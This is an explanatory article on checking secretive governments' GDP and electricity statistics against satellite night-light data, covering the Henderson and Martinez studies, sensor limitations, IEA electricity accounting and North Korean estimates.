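# Checking a Secretive State's Output and Electricity Figures with Night Lights and Other Outside Measurements

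## How an outsider can check a government's figures

Outsiders can seldom audit a secretive government's economic statistics, but they can compare them with other measurements of the same economy. Economists have done this with the light that satellites record at night, and with electricity use, rail freight and air pollution. Most of this work concerns the growth figures of authoritarian states, especially China. A newer use of the same reasoning is to work out whether a state's published energy statistics would reveal a large AI data center that it had hidden from its rivals.

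### GDP and the ways it goes wrong

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. To avoid double counting, GDP includes the steel that a carmaker buys only as part of the price of the car. A national statistical agency, such as China's National Bureau of Statistics, compiles the figure, and nearly every agency follows an international rulebook called the System of National Accounts. To calculate real growth, the agency must also remove the effect of inflation, so an error in measuring inflation causes an error in the growth rate. For example, if output at current prices rises 10 percent and prices rise 5 percent, real growth is about 5 percent, but an agency that puts inflation at 3 percent will publish growth of about 7 percent.

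Governments have reasons to prefer high growth figures. Growth is evidence of competent rule, which matters most where there are no free elections to provide other evidence, and it reassures lenders. Local officials may have a stronger motive than the center if their superiors promote them for growth. China's national bureau already discounts what the provinces send it, since the provinces' GDP figures add up to more than the national figure. The gap averaged 5.6 percent from 2004 to 2013 in the data assembled by Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*. By 2015 it was about 7 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Challenges in Measuring China's Economic Growth* (2017), a summary of work by the economists Michael Owyang and Hannah Shell.

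Official figures can be wrong without being dishonest, because agencies in poor countries have few staff and must guess at the output of street traders and small farms that keep no accounts. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) illustrates the size of such errors by comparing two editions of the Penn World Tables, a standard international data set. Between the 2002 and 2006 editions, the changes in countries' average growth rates for 1970 to 1999 had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points a year, while average growth over the period was 1.56 percent. Honest errors can also understate growth. Jamaica's official growth averaged 0.3 percent a year in the 1990s, but an International Monetary Fund study of electricity consumption concluded that this was 2.7 points too low because the informal economy had grown unrecorded.

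Smoothing is a different fault, in which the agency makes booms and slumps look smaller than they were, though the long-run average may be about right. China's series is less volatile than those of other countries, and Owyang and Shell follow an earlier analysis in blaming technique more than politics. Falsification means knowingly reporting a wrong number, and Owyang and Shell think China's national figures are probably not falsified. They point out that the bureau was set up to count farm output and the production of state factories, and then had to measure a fast-growing private service sector. They also cite China's rise in a World Bank score of statistical capacity, from the 38th percentile of low- and middle-income countries in 2004 to the 83rd in 2016. This is weaker evidence, because the score rates sources and methods, and an agency with excellent methods can still publish a false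 total.

These faults should look different when official figures are compared with an outside measurement. Steady exaggeration keeps the official figures above the outside measurement, smoothing puts them below it in booms and above it in slumps, and honest error scatters them on both sides.

### Truth plus error

Nobody observes true output. Henderson and his co-authors therefore treat the official figure and the satellite measurement as two flawed readings of it:

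official growth = true growth + official error

growth in lights = β × true growth + error in the lights

In their symbols, z = y + ε_z and x = βy + ε_x. The number β is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity (here light) that goes with a one percent change in another (here output). Dividing the second equation by β and subtracting it from the first removes the unseen truth:

z − x/β = ε_z − ε_x/β

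The gap between the official growth figure and the growth implied by night lights equals the error in the official figure minus the error in the lights-based estimate. A single gap does not show how much of it comes from each error.

| Situation | Official growth | Outside measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government exaggerates and the check is nearly right | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The government is honest, but growth came from software rather than steel, which gives off more light | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
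| The government exaggerates, and the same officials adjust the check to match | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

An honest government and a dishonest one can show the same gap between official figures and night lights, and the most thorough falsifier shows no gap. The method therefore needs data from many countries, provinces or years, and the assumption that errors in the lights are unrelated to errors in the official figures (independent error, or cov(ε_x, ε_z) = 0). If that assumption holds, the lights will understate output about as often for honest governments as for dishonest ones, so the difference in gaps between the two groups will come from the official figures. Whatever the two series have in common must then come from true output.

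Clark and colleagues defend the assumption that errors in the lights are unrelated to errors in GDP by listing the sources of each. Weather and aging satellites distort the lights, while misreporting and the methods of statistical offices distort GDP, and it is hard to see how one would affect the other. They are more cautious about electricity. Because lamps run on it, light and electricity use can rise together for reasons unrelated to output, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. The assumption can also fail without any tampering. If authoritarian countries happened to grow mostly in industries that emit little light, the error in the lights would be correlated with the type of government, and averaging would not remove it.

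Researchers have to estimate β from official GDP figures. Random errors in those figures do little harm. But if every government inflated its growth by the same proportion, the fitted relationship would absorb the inflation and the check would not detect it. The comparison therefore mainly shows which governments exaggerate more than others. The same problem arises within China in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025), which fits the relationship between lights and output to national GDP and applies it to prefectures, the tier of government below the province. Reported local GDP exceeded the prediction by about 2.3 percentage points on average between 2011 and 2019. As the paper notes, any inflation in the national figure would make this gap an underestimate of local exaggeration, and a relationship that holds for the nation may not fit a prefecture.

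### What the satellites record

The longest series of night lights comes from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), a line of US military weather satellites. The Air Force wanted to see clouds by moonlight, which is 400,000 times dimmer than sunlight, so engineers added a tube that amplifies faint light. The first images also showed cities, which came as a considerable surprise, as Elvidge and colleagues (2022) recount in *Fifty years of nightly global low-light imaging satellite observations*. Elvidge's group makes the annual maps that economists use, which cover 1992 to 2013. The group discards nights with moonlight, cloud, aurora or stray sunlight, filters out fires and averages what remains, about 39 nights a year for a typical spot. Each cell of the map, a little under one square kilometer at the equator, has a brightness value, a whole number from 0 to 63. Adding up these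 values gives the total for a province or a country.

The DMSP sensor was designed to detect clouds and measures light poorly. *Night Lights in Economics* (Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson, 2020) gives the fullest account of its faults. The sensor's amplification changes over the lunar month and the data do not record the setting, so the same street can have different readings on two nights. Readings also differ between satellites. In 2008, the average for lit cells in China was 10.7 from one satellite and 16.6 from another. Sicily's population and wiring hardly changed, so its DMSP brightness should have been almost constant, but it moved by about 6 percent a year on average, which is as large as the growth rates in dispute. Comparing countries within the same year removes the noise that affects them all alike, and Gibson and colleagues advise a further correction for each satellite.

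Another problem is that cells in bright city centers can reach the maximum value of 63, after which additional light does not raise the reading. Gibson and colleagues put the share of such saturated cells at about 6 percent worldwide, and Henderson and colleagues put it at 0.1 percent. The difference probably depends on whether unlit land is counted. One statistical reconstruction suggests that the brightest 4 percent of cells emit about a third of the world's light, nearly double their share in the capped data. An accurate growth figure can therefore look inflated, because a boom in an already bright city adds little to the measured light.

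Light also spills into neighboring cells. The sensor collects light from a wide ellipse on the ground and assigns all of it to a small pixel at the center, and the satellite then merges pixels into blocks 2.7 kilometers across to save memory. Gibson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers lit a single point in dark wilderness with sodium lamps. The point appeared in four to ten pixels, on average 2.9 kilometers from its true position. The raw data overstated the built-up area by 77 percent across 15 cities. This has little effect on national totals, because most of the misplaced light stays inside the country, but figures for a single town or a border district can be badly wrong.

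The wilderness experiment needed eight 1,000-watt lamps, shielded to direct their light upward, before the satellite detected anything. Village lighting is far weaker. In Burkina Faso, 83 of 147 towns and cities never appeared in 21 years of DMSP data. Farming adds to GDP without adding much light, and in a comparison of about 150 countries, light tended to fall as GDP rose where agriculture made up more than a fifth of the economy. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) identifies Kenya as the country, of the five it studies, where lights are most likely to miss output from farms, informal businesses and places without electricity.

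Since 2012 the data have come from a better instrument, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS). Its pixels measure 742 meters on a side, it distinguishes 16,384 levels of brightness compared with DMSP's 64, and it is calibrated in flight against sunlight. In VIIRS data, Sicily's brightness changes by only 1.7 percent a year. VIIRS passes over at about 1:30 a.m. and DMSP at about 7:30 p.m. Many economics papers put the DMSP pass between 8:30 and 10:00 p.m., an error that Gibson and colleagues correct. Most village lamps are off by 1:30 a.m., and the share of Burkina Faso's towns that could be detected rose only from 40 percent with DMSP to 45 percent with VIIRS.

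Neither instrument detects blue light, and LED lamps emit more of it than the sodium lamps they replace. When Tucson, Arizona, changed its streetlights to LEDs in 2016, its recorded brightness fell, though dimming the lights after midnight may have contributed. A country's output can therefore appear to fall when it modernizes its street lighting. NASA's *Suomi NPP Observations to Cease on November 2, 2026* (2026) announced the end of data from the first VIIRS satellite, but two newer satellites carry the same kind of instrument, so the supply of data looks secure for now.

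### How electricity figures come about

Electricity statistics use both power and energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses or produces electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount used or produced over a period, measured in watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a thousand gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site that draws a constant 1 GW uses 1 × 24 × 31 = 744 GWh, or 0.744 TWh, in a 31-day month and 8.76 TWh in a year. Engineers usually describe data centers by their power, while governments publish energy figures, so comparing the two requires this conversion.

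The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes electricity accounts for most of the world, but it relies on governments' figures and does no metering of its own. Governments report their figures on the *Electricity and Heat Annual Questionnaire 2024 and Historical Revisions* (2025), a form the IEA shares with Eurostat and the United Nations. The account starts with gross production, which operators measure at the generators. Subtracting what the power stations use gives net production. Statisticians then add imports and subtract exports, electricity that goes into storage, and losses in the wires to get calculated consumption. Separate surveys of households, industries and other users give observed consumption, and the IEA calls the gap between the two figures the "statistical difference".

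A country that neither trades nor stores electricity might generate 100 terawatt-hours. Its power stations use 5 and its wires lose 6, which leaves 89. If consumption in the surveys totals 88, the statistical difference is 1. If the government tried to hide a factory using 3 terawatt-hours by deleting it from the survey results, the difference would rise to 4. To keep the difference at 1, it would also have to lower reported production, raise reported losses (the form has a line for theft) or assign the 3 terawatt-hours to another user.

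Factories with their own power plants are harder to check. The IEA calls them "autoproducers" and asks governments to report all the electricity these factories generate, including what never reaches the public grid. If a government leaves out both the plant and the factory it serves, reported production and consumption fall by the same amount, so the account still balances.

Consumption figures are also less detailed than they look. The IEA's *Electricity information* (2026), the guide to the published database, warns that most countries have trouble breaking industrial use down by branch. The database groups information services, the class that includes data centers, with shops, hospitals and offices in one large category of commercial and public services. It puts military use under "not elsewhere specified", together with anything for which a government has given no separate figure.

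A government can dim its night lights by switching off street lamps, but it cannot alter a foreign satellite's archive of them. Its electricity, freight and bank-loan figures come from the same state whose GDP is in doubt, and the main safeguard is that officials have little reason to falsify them. An official whose promotion depends on GDP gains little by inflating rail tonnage, and a utility needs correct meter readings to bill its customers. But officials have a reason to understate energy use once their superiors start judging them on energy saving, and a state that wants to hide a large computing site has more reason to falsify its electricity figures than its GDP.

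## Night lights against official growth in 188 countries

Henderson and colleagues matched official GDP with DMSP night lights for 188 countries from 1992 to 2008, which gave them 3,015 annual observations. They left out a few places where changes in light could not reflect changes in output, such as Singapore, much of which is already as bright as the sensor can record, and Equatorial Guinea, where nearly all the light comes from gas burning at oil wells. They wanted to improve growth figures for countries with weak statistical offices, but other economists have since used their estimates to look for exaggerated growth figures.

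### From light to growth

The basic equation is:

ln(GDP) = ψ × ln(lights) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect accounts for anything lasting about a country, such as bright street lighting, and the year effect covers whatever affects all countries' figures at once, including a change of satellite. The number ψ then shows how much more GDP a country reports when its lights grow faster than is usual for that country and year.

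The estimate of ψ was 0.277, with a standard error of 0.031, so 10 percent more light went with about 2.7 percent more GDP. The equation accounts for 77 percent of the variation in GDP within countries, mostly because of the year effects. Lights alone account for 21 percent. To measure long-run growth, Henderson and his co-authors compared the average of 1992 and 1993 with the average of 2005 and 2006 in 170 countries. The elasticity was 0.320, and lights accounted for 28 percent of the differences in growth.

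Across the whole sample, the elasticity of GDP with respect to light was almost the same when light fell (0.279) as when it rose (0.274). This eases the worry that lights would not show recessions because lamps stay on in a slump. In Indonesia's 1998 crisis, however, light fell only 6 percent while GDP fell 13 percent. Electricity consumption predicted GDP about as well as lights did, but figures existed for only 61 percent of the observations.

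The elasticity β introduced earlier runs the other way, from output to light, and ψ is much smaller than 1/β. The reason is noise in the lights. If σ_y² is the variance of true growth and σ_x² the variance of the noise, then:

ψ = (1/β) × β²σ_y² / (β²σ_y² + σ_x²)

The fraction on the right is always below one, and it shrinks as the noise grows. The flatter slope is right for prediction, because much of any change in light is noise. But it also pulls every prediction toward the average, so it tends to underestimate growth in countries that grow very fast.

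### How much weight the lights deserve

The combined estimate of growth is a weighted average:

combined growth = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

The best λ is the one that makes the expected squared error smallest. If errors in the lights are unrelated to errors in the official figures, the variance of the combined error is λ²σ_z² + (1 − λ)²V. Here σ_z² is the variance of the official error and V is the variance of the error in the lights-based prediction, which works out as σ_y²σ_x² / (β²σ_y² + σ_x²). Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives:

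λ = V / (σ_z² + V)

The worse the official figures, the more weight goes to the lights.

The formula needs four unknown quantities (β and three variances), but the data supply only three facts: the variance of official growth, the variance of light growth and the covariance between them. Henderson and colleagues closed the gap with an assumption. The World Bank had scored the statistical capacity of 113 low- and middle-income countries in their sample from 0 to 10, and 30 of them scored 3 or less. For the other 83, the economists assumed that 90 percent of the variance in official growth was real. The rest then follows. For growth over the 13 years, σ_y² is 0.054, σ_x² is 0.128 and β is 1.15, while σ_z² is 0.037 in the 30 weak countries and 0.006 in the others. So:

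V = 0.054 × 0.128 / (1.15² × 0.054 + 0.128) = 0.0347

λ (weak statistics) = 0.0347 / (0.037 + 0.0347) = 0.48

λ (better statistics) = 0.0347 / (0.006 + 0.0347) = 0.85

These variances imply that in the weak countries, the typical error is about 1.5 percentage points a year in official growth and 1.4 points in growth predicted from lights. Combining the two cuts the typical error to about 1.0 point. In the other countries, the official error is about 0.6 points, and adding the lights barely changes it.

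The 90 percent is a guess, and the weights are sensitive to it. If official growth in the better countries were entirely accurate, the weight on the weak countries' official figures would be 0.56. If only 60 percent of the variance in the better countries' official growth were real, the weight would be 0.26.

### Myanmar, China and India

Myanmar, then under military rule, reported growth of 10.02 percent a year, while its lights implied 3.26 percent. The weights apply to growth in logarithms, which is ln(1.1002) = 0.0955 for the official figure and ln(1.0326) = 0.0321 for the lights. The combined figure is 0.484 × 0.0955 + 0.516 × 0.0321 = 0.0628, or 6.48 percent a year. With the other two weights just given, it would be 7.0 or 5.0 percent. An early VoxEU account of the project, which covered 1992 to 2003 and used a different assumption about reliability, put Myanmar's growth at 8.6 percent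 officially, 3.4 percent from lights and 4.6 percent combined.

| Country | Official growth (% a year) | Predicted from lights | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.02 | 3.26 | 6.48 |
| Vietnam | 7.60 | 5.80 | 6.67 |
| Angola | 6.99 | 3.88 | 5.37 |
| Liberia | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.89 |
| Haiti | −0.28 | 2.73 | 1.27 |
| Burundi | −0.71 | 2.89 | 1.13 |

The upward corrections call for caution. Because the fitted line has a constant term, it predicts growth of about 2.8 percent a year even for a country whose lights did not change. Lights in Burundi and Haiti hardly changed, so their predicted growth is close to that value, and their corrections mostly reflect the growth that other countries reported.

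Using data assembled by Henderson's group, Owyang and Shell (2017) write in *China's Economic Data* that China's reported growth from 1992 to 2006 was about 122 percent and the growth predicted from lights was 57 percent. These figures make sense as log points multiplied by 100. They cannot be ordinary percentages, because a rise of 122 percent over 13 years is only 6.3 percent a year. The same article gives official growth of 24.7 percent from 1997 to 2000, or 7.6 percent a year, and those were slow years for China. Read as log points, reported growth was 1.22, a rise of about 239 percent, or 9.8 percent a year. Growth predicted from lights was 0.57, a rise of about 77 percent, or 4.5 percent a year.

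The article concludes that growth could be overstated by as much as 65 percent, but this figure is also a difference in log points (0.65). It means that the official figures make the economy of 2005–06 about 1.9 times as large, relative to its starting point, as the lights do. Only Myanmar had a larger gap. For India, Owyang and Shell give only the gap, which is 0.39 log points in total, a factor of about 1.5, and 0.03 log points a year. The gaps for Brazil and Russia were much smaller.

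Much of China's gap would exist even if its statistics were perfect, because the fitted line is flat. If the official growth of 1.22 log points were exactly right, it would be 0.73 above the average for the 113 countries, and China's lights should have grown by 1.15 × 0.73 = 0.84 log points more than average. The fitted line has a slope of 0.327, so it would put China's growth only 0.327 × 0.84 = 0.27 above average. Predicted growth would be 0.49 + 0.27 = 0.76, which is 0.46 below the true figure.

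So roughly 0.46 of the 0.65 gap is not evidence of dishonest reporting. The remaining 0.19 is about 0.015 log points a year. Noise in the lights typically shifts a prediction by 0.12, so the remainder only hints at exaggeration. For Myanmar, the same calculation leaves about 0.35, three times the typical noise. Henderson and his co-authors also doubted Myanmar's figures because the economy was closed and largely outside the market, and the regime was not averse to inflating them.

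India also has a large gap, although it is a democracy with a good World Bank score, so a large gap may not be a sign of political manipulation. Neither India nor China is among the 30 countries with weak statistics. If China's official growth gets the 0.85 weight used for countries outside that group, its combined estimate is about 9.0 percent a year, not far below the official 9.8. But that weight is based on the assumption that official errors are random, and a competent statistical office under political orders would deserve less trust. Separating the effect of politics from that of fast growth requires comparing many free and less free countries. Martinez did this and found that the same growth in lights goes with higher reported growth in less free countries.

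Owyang and Shell also show a second estimate, in which each country has its own growth trend. After 1996 this estimate follows China's official growth closely, though with larger swings. Because the trend comes from official data, the agreement cannot show that the average official growth rate is correct. It suggests that official growth moved in the right direction from year to year, but that the official figures smoothed the swings.

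### When lights add information

In *The Value of Luminosity Data as a Proxy for Economic Statistics* (2010, final version 2011), Chen and Nordhaus applied a variant of the same method to whole countries and to squares of one degree of latitude and longitude. They graded countries by the quality of their statistics. Nordhaus told the US National Science Foundation that lights may add something in the two lowest grades, D and E, because the standard accounts there are so poor. Where statistics are good, their errors are small compared with the errors in the lights data.

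The two teams agree on that pattern, which the formula for λ also implies, but Chen and Nordhaus give lights less weight. In a later study, they found DMSP lights unreliable as a measure of growth over time, though helpful for estimating output per person in countries with bad GDP data. That is a problem for anyone using lights to check a government's growth claims. In Henderson's results, lights clearly move with GDP but leave more than 70 percent of the differences in long-run growth unexplained.

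### Does a better sensor help?

DMSP's blurring and its ceiling of 63 might explain part of this weakness. Gibson (2020), in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*, tested DMSP and VIIRS on almost 300 European regions, where GDP figures are reliable. Both sensors were working in 2013, but no cleaned annual VIIRS map existed for that year, so Gibson built one by adding up six winter months and deleting cells that later maps showed as unlit. He then predicted each region's GDP from its total light, allowing for differences between countries.

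VIIRS lights accounted for 76 percent of the variation in regional GDP and DMSP lights for 46 percent. Over four versions of the test, the predictive power of VIIRS was 80 percent higher on average. Maps of London show why DMSP does worse. It gives 77 percent of the city's cells the maximum value, so Heathrow airport looks no brighter than the suburbs around it, while in VIIRS data the airport is the brightest place in the city.

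The old DMSP sensor also distorts elasticities. It compresses differences in light, so if one region emits 10 percent more than another, DMSP records about 7 percent more. A study that uses DMSP to measure an event's effect on local light will therefore understate that effect by about a quarter. When lights are used to predict GDP, as in a check on official figures, compression makes the slope steeper and random noise makes it flatter. Noise had the larger effect in Europe, where the elasticity of GDP with respect to light was 0.63 with DMSP and 0.93 with VIIRS. Blurring distorted the results more than the sensor's brightness ceiling did.

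This test compared places in a single year, and Gibson says it does not settle how well either sensor tracks growth. He cites work on US states in which lights accounted for 70 percent of the differences in GDP but, even with VIIRS, less than 4 percent of the differences in annual GDP growth.

The longest test of growth so far is *Illuminating the Global South*, by Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025). They corrected the DMSP maps for blurring and the brightness ceiling, then trained a machine-learning model to convert VIIRS maps into the older format, producing one series from 1992 to 2023. Across countries, the elasticity of GDP growth with respect to light growth was about 0.25 for 1992 to 2019, somewhat below Henderson's 0.32. It was only 0.15 to 0.17 with annual or five-year data.

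The corrections made little difference to these national results, though they greatly improved comparisons of small areas. Blurring and the ceiling therefore probably did not distort Henderson's national estimates much. VIIRS also did not produce a consistently steeper slope. In the original VIIRS data for 2014 to 2019, the elasticity was 0.15 for the world and 0.40 for Africa, so a single worldwide conversion from light to growth hides large differences between regions.

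*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* found similar differences between countries when it compared places within each one. In Italy and the United States, and roughly in Brazil, localities with 10 percent more light had about 10 percent more GDP or income. In Indonesia and Kenya the response was much weaker, and each unit of light corresponded to more output. The Indonesian elasticity moved toward one when the economists merged districts into provinces, so the result also depends on the size of the areas compared. *Place-Based Policy from Space* (2026) adds that the link is weakest in dim, thinly populated areas, where the sensor's faults are also largest in relative terms.

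Light also measures the amount of activity in a place better than the prosperity of its residents. *Correlation Between Nighttime Light and Various Statistical Indicators in Japan* (Otomo, 2026) found that brightness in DMSP data for Japanese municipalities accounted for 88 percent of the variation in shop density but only 14 percent of that in average household income.

### North Korea

North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, so there is no official growth figure to combine with the lights. Between 1992 and 2008, average brightness fell 7.4 percent in North Korea and rose 72 percent in South Korea, where GDP rose 119 percent. Different satellites recorded the 1992 and 2008 lights, so the exact changes are doubtful, but the change of satellite can't explain such a large contrast between the two countries.

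The usual source for North Korean growth is the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. It estimates physical output, such as tons of steel and rice, with help from South Korean intelligence, and values it with weights from South Korea's own accounts. *Studying Economic Black Holes* (Haggard, Kim and Lee, 2025) compares this series with one that an earlier study built from DMSP lights. Both show GDP per person falling during the famine of the 1990s. After 2000 the central bank's series stays flat while the lights-based one climbs, and the gap widens from the mid-to-late 2000s, when private markets were spreading. A count of steel and rice would miss that trade, so the lights-based series may well be more accurate, but there is no reliable third series to check them against.

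Estimates of the level of income are less certain. *What do we know about poverty in North Korea?* (Crespo Cuaresma, Danylo and colleagues, 2020) used VIIRS data to estimate GDP per person at about $790 in 2018, in 2011 prices adjusted for purchasing power. The CIA's figure for 2015 was $1,700. The paper also estimated that about 60 percent of North Koreans lived in extreme poverty, on less than $1.90 a day, compared with about 40 percent by other methods.

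To estimate poverty from night lights, the researchers first converted light to GDP using a relationship derived from Chinese prefectures. They took population from the 2008 census and assumed the same growth rate for every province. For the distribution of income, they used seven economies that resembled North Korea in age structure, education, employment and income, including Romania in 1999, Madagascar in 2002 and Bangladesh in 2016. They also corrected a jump in the VIIRS data after 2016 by extending South Korea's earlier trend, which gave a correction of 9.43 percent. The recovery they report for 2016 to 2018 depends partly on this correction.

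The Chinese conversion is the weakest part of the estimate. If North Korea is more like Kenya or Indonesia than China, each unit of light stands for more output than in a richer country, and $790 is too low. Rationed electricity and daytime farm work would also push the estimate down, while lit monuments and prestige projects, which produce little, would push it up. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their estimated poverty rate tended to rise when the Bank of Korea reported weaker growth, but that comparison covers only 2013 to 2016.

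Comparisons within the country depend less on converting light to output accurately, because a wrong conversion affects every county alike. Haggard and colleagues describe a study of the United Nations sanctions of 2016 and 2017. The researchers inferred each county's industries from the companies that state newspapers mentioned, then compared quarterly VIIRS light in counties that the sanctions hit hard with light in the rest. The exposed counties dimmed more. Pihyeon, which has garment factories and petrochemical plants, dimmed most, while Yangdeok, which makes furniture and processes food, was least affected. 38 North's *A New Look at North Korea's Economic Redistribution During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) similarly uses monthly VIIRS maps to trace how activity shifted between Pyongyang and the other regions from January 2020 to January 2022. Such studies can show which places did worse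 than others, but to estimate how much output those places lost, researchers again need a conversion from elsewhere, which the sanctions study took from Chinese counties.

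## Do dictatorships overstate their growth?

Some dictatorships have falsified statistics. Stalin had claimed a Soviet population of 168 million, and when the 1937 census counted 162 million, he had the census officials sent to Siberia or shot. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests and their superiors exaggerated them again, until reported grain output for 1958 was 50 percent above the true figure. Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019) recount both cases in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, along with some from elected governments. Argentina, for example, declared inflation of about 10 percent in 2011, when independent sources put it at 25 percent or more. These cases do not show whether dictatorships in general overstate their growth, or by how much.

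Magee and Doces (2015), in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, made an early attempt to measure this with night lights. They compared the growth reported by dictatorships with that reported by democracies whose lights grew equally fast, and estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. But honest dictatorships could show the same gap if their growth produced less light. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used a different comparison to deal with this problem and estimated that dictatorships overstate growth by about 35 percent, now the best-known figure on the subject.

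### What Martinez compared

The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago. It uses lights data from DMSP and GDP figures from the World Bank, which collects them from governments. It measures autocracy with ratings from Freedom House, a US organization whose analysts score every country each year on political rights and civil liberties. In the coding Martinez set out in an earlier draft, the average of the two scores runs from 0 for the freest countries to 6 for the least free, with countries below 2 classed as "free" and those above 4 as "not free". Critics have accused Freedom House of favoring US allies, so Martinez also tried other indexes.

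He started from the equation that Henderson and colleagues used and added three terms. If A is the autocracy score:

ln(GDP) = φ₀ × ln(lights) + φ₁ × A + φ₂ × A² + φ₃ × [A × ln(lights)] + country effect + year effect + error

φ₀ is the elasticity of GDP with respect to lights in the freest countries, where A is zero. φ₁ and φ₂ let GDP be higher or lower under autocracy when lights are the same. φ₃ is the autocracy gradient, the amount by which the elasticity rises with each point on the scale. For a country with score A, the elasticity is φ₀ + φ₃A.

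To turn the gradient into a rate of exaggeration, suppose that an honest government reports growth of φ₀ times the growth in its lights, and that a government with score A multiplies its growth by 1 + sA. Then:

reported growth = (1 + sA) × φ₀ × growth in lights

reported growth = φ₀ × growth in lights + sφ₀ × A × growth in lights

The last term corresponds to the interaction in the regression, so φ₃ = sφ₀ and s = φ₃/φ₀. An overstatement of 35 percent means that 1 + sA is 1.35, so a government whose economy grew by 2 percent reports 1.35 × 2 = 2.7 percent. The 35 percent applies to the growth rate, not to the level of GDP, but the error accumulates. After 13 years, an economy that grew by 2 percent a year and reported 2.7 would look about 9 percent larger than it was. One that grew by 6 percent and reported 8.1 would look 29 percent larger.

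This approach detects only exaggeration that is proportional to growth. In the model, a government that added one percentage point every year would leave φ₃ at zero. The addition would affect φ₁, which also reflects real differences between regimes. Martinez therefore considers φ₁ uninterpretable, though Magee and Doces relied on a similar coefficient. In his own data, countries with the same lights reported slightly lower GDP when they were less free, the opposite of what Magee and Doces found. He attributes the difference to their use of yearly changes without country effects.

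Because the equation treats exaggeration as proportional, it also implies that a dictatorship whose economy shrank by 2 percent would report a fall of 2.7 percent, which no dictator would want. If a regime hid its slumps, its reported figures would move less with the lights, and φ₃ would be smaller. The gradient is therefore more likely to reflect growth inflated over many years than hidden recessions.

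The method assumes that, without manipulation, a given amount of growth would come with the same increase in light under every type of government. An honest dictatorship whose growth gave off 26 percent less light would have the same elasticity as one that overstated its growth by 35 percent, because 1/0.74 is 1.35. Most of the debate about the study is over whether something other than lying could produce a difference that large.

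### How the estimate changed

Martinez first circulated the work as *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017). The version of April 2018 used exactly the data on lights and GDP that Henderson's team had published, so that nobody could suspect him of choosing convenient definitions. It covered 179 countries from 1992 to 2008. The elasticity was 0.238 in the freest countries and rose by 0.012 with each point, so s was 0.012/0.238 = 0.05. For the least free countries:

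elasticity = 0.238 + 6 × 0.012 = 0.310

overstatement = 0.310/0.238 = 1.30, or 30 percent

The abstract of that draft gave a range of 15 to 30 percent for the most autocratic regimes. The lower end came from Polity IV, an academic index that relies more on formal institutions. Other choices gave still other answers:

| Test in the 2018 draft | Implied overstatement |
|---|---|
| Least free against freest, Freedom House score | 30% |
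| The same, with a separate elasticity for each score | 39% |
| The same, with each country also allowed its own elasticity | 22% |
| Most against least autocratic, Polity IV score | 15% |
| All "not free" countries against all "free" ones | 11% |
| Autocracies against democracies, Freedom House and Polity IV combined | 7% |
| Growth over the whole period, least free against freest | about 40% |

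The smaller numbers mostly come from broad groupings, which put moderately repressive governments together with the worst. A minimal definition of democracy, based on elections and changes of the party in power, gave no statistically significant gradient. Martinez takes this to mean that elections alone do not keep governments from misreporting statistics.

He attributes the larger long-run figure to compounding, since each year's exaggeration builds on the last. But compounding can't explain it when growth is measured in logarithms. If every year's log growth is reported as 1.3 times the true figure, total log growth over 13 years is also 1.3 times the true figure. Something else must explain the difference between 30 and 40 percent, and it may be imprecision in the estimates.

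In the published version, the gradient is 0.022, nearly double the draft's. The increase may come from the five additional years of data or from revisions to older figures. If the elasticity for the freest countries is still near 0.238, a country with a score of 1 has an elasticity of 0.26 and one with a score of 5 has 0.348, which is 34 percent higher. This fits Martinez's explanation to VOA (2022), the US government's international broadcaster, that the figure compares stable democracies with more authoritarian regimes. A university page for the 2021 working paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, gives a maximum, "as much as 35%", while the journal's abstract gives an average, "approximately 35%", which is the version readers usually quote.

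### Motive and opportunity

If officials inflate the figures, the gradient should be larger when they have more to gain and smaller when others can check their work. The published study reports both patterns, and the 2018 draft describes the tests in detail.

The gradient was larger in years of relatively low growth, when a government has more bad news to hide. Martinez identified these years from the lights because the official figures were in doubt. A year can therefore count as slow just because the satellite recorded too little light. This weakens the test, though it is not obvious why it would matter more in dictatorships. In the draft, Martinez also found a larger gradient in the year before an election, but that result deserves less weight because it is not in the main text of the 2021 version.

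Foreign aid provides another test. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that serves the poorest countries, gives grants and cheap loans to countries whose national income is below a threshold. A government near the threshold has a reason to look poor. Once its country passes the threshold and loses the aid, that reason disappears, but the usual temptation to look successful remains. Among countries that were eligible at the start, Martinez found a gradient only after they had passed the threshold. This is some of his best evidence, because countries are unlikely to change how they light streets and houses just because they lose eligibility for aid. Still, countries that pass the threshold have usually just grown quickly, perhaps by opening mines or building factories, and this may change how much light accompanies a given amount of growth.

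Governments have more opportunity to exaggerate some components of GDP than others. GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Household surveys provide much of the evidence on consumption, and trading partners keep their own records of imports and exports. But figures for government spending and much of investment depend on what ministries and state companies report about themselves. Martinez repeated the regression for each component. The lights moved with all of them, but he found a gradient only for investment and government spending. He concluded that the exaggeration enters through the information statisticians receive, not through someone raising the final total. In a 2022 interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, where he then taught, he described the same pattern in the finished study.

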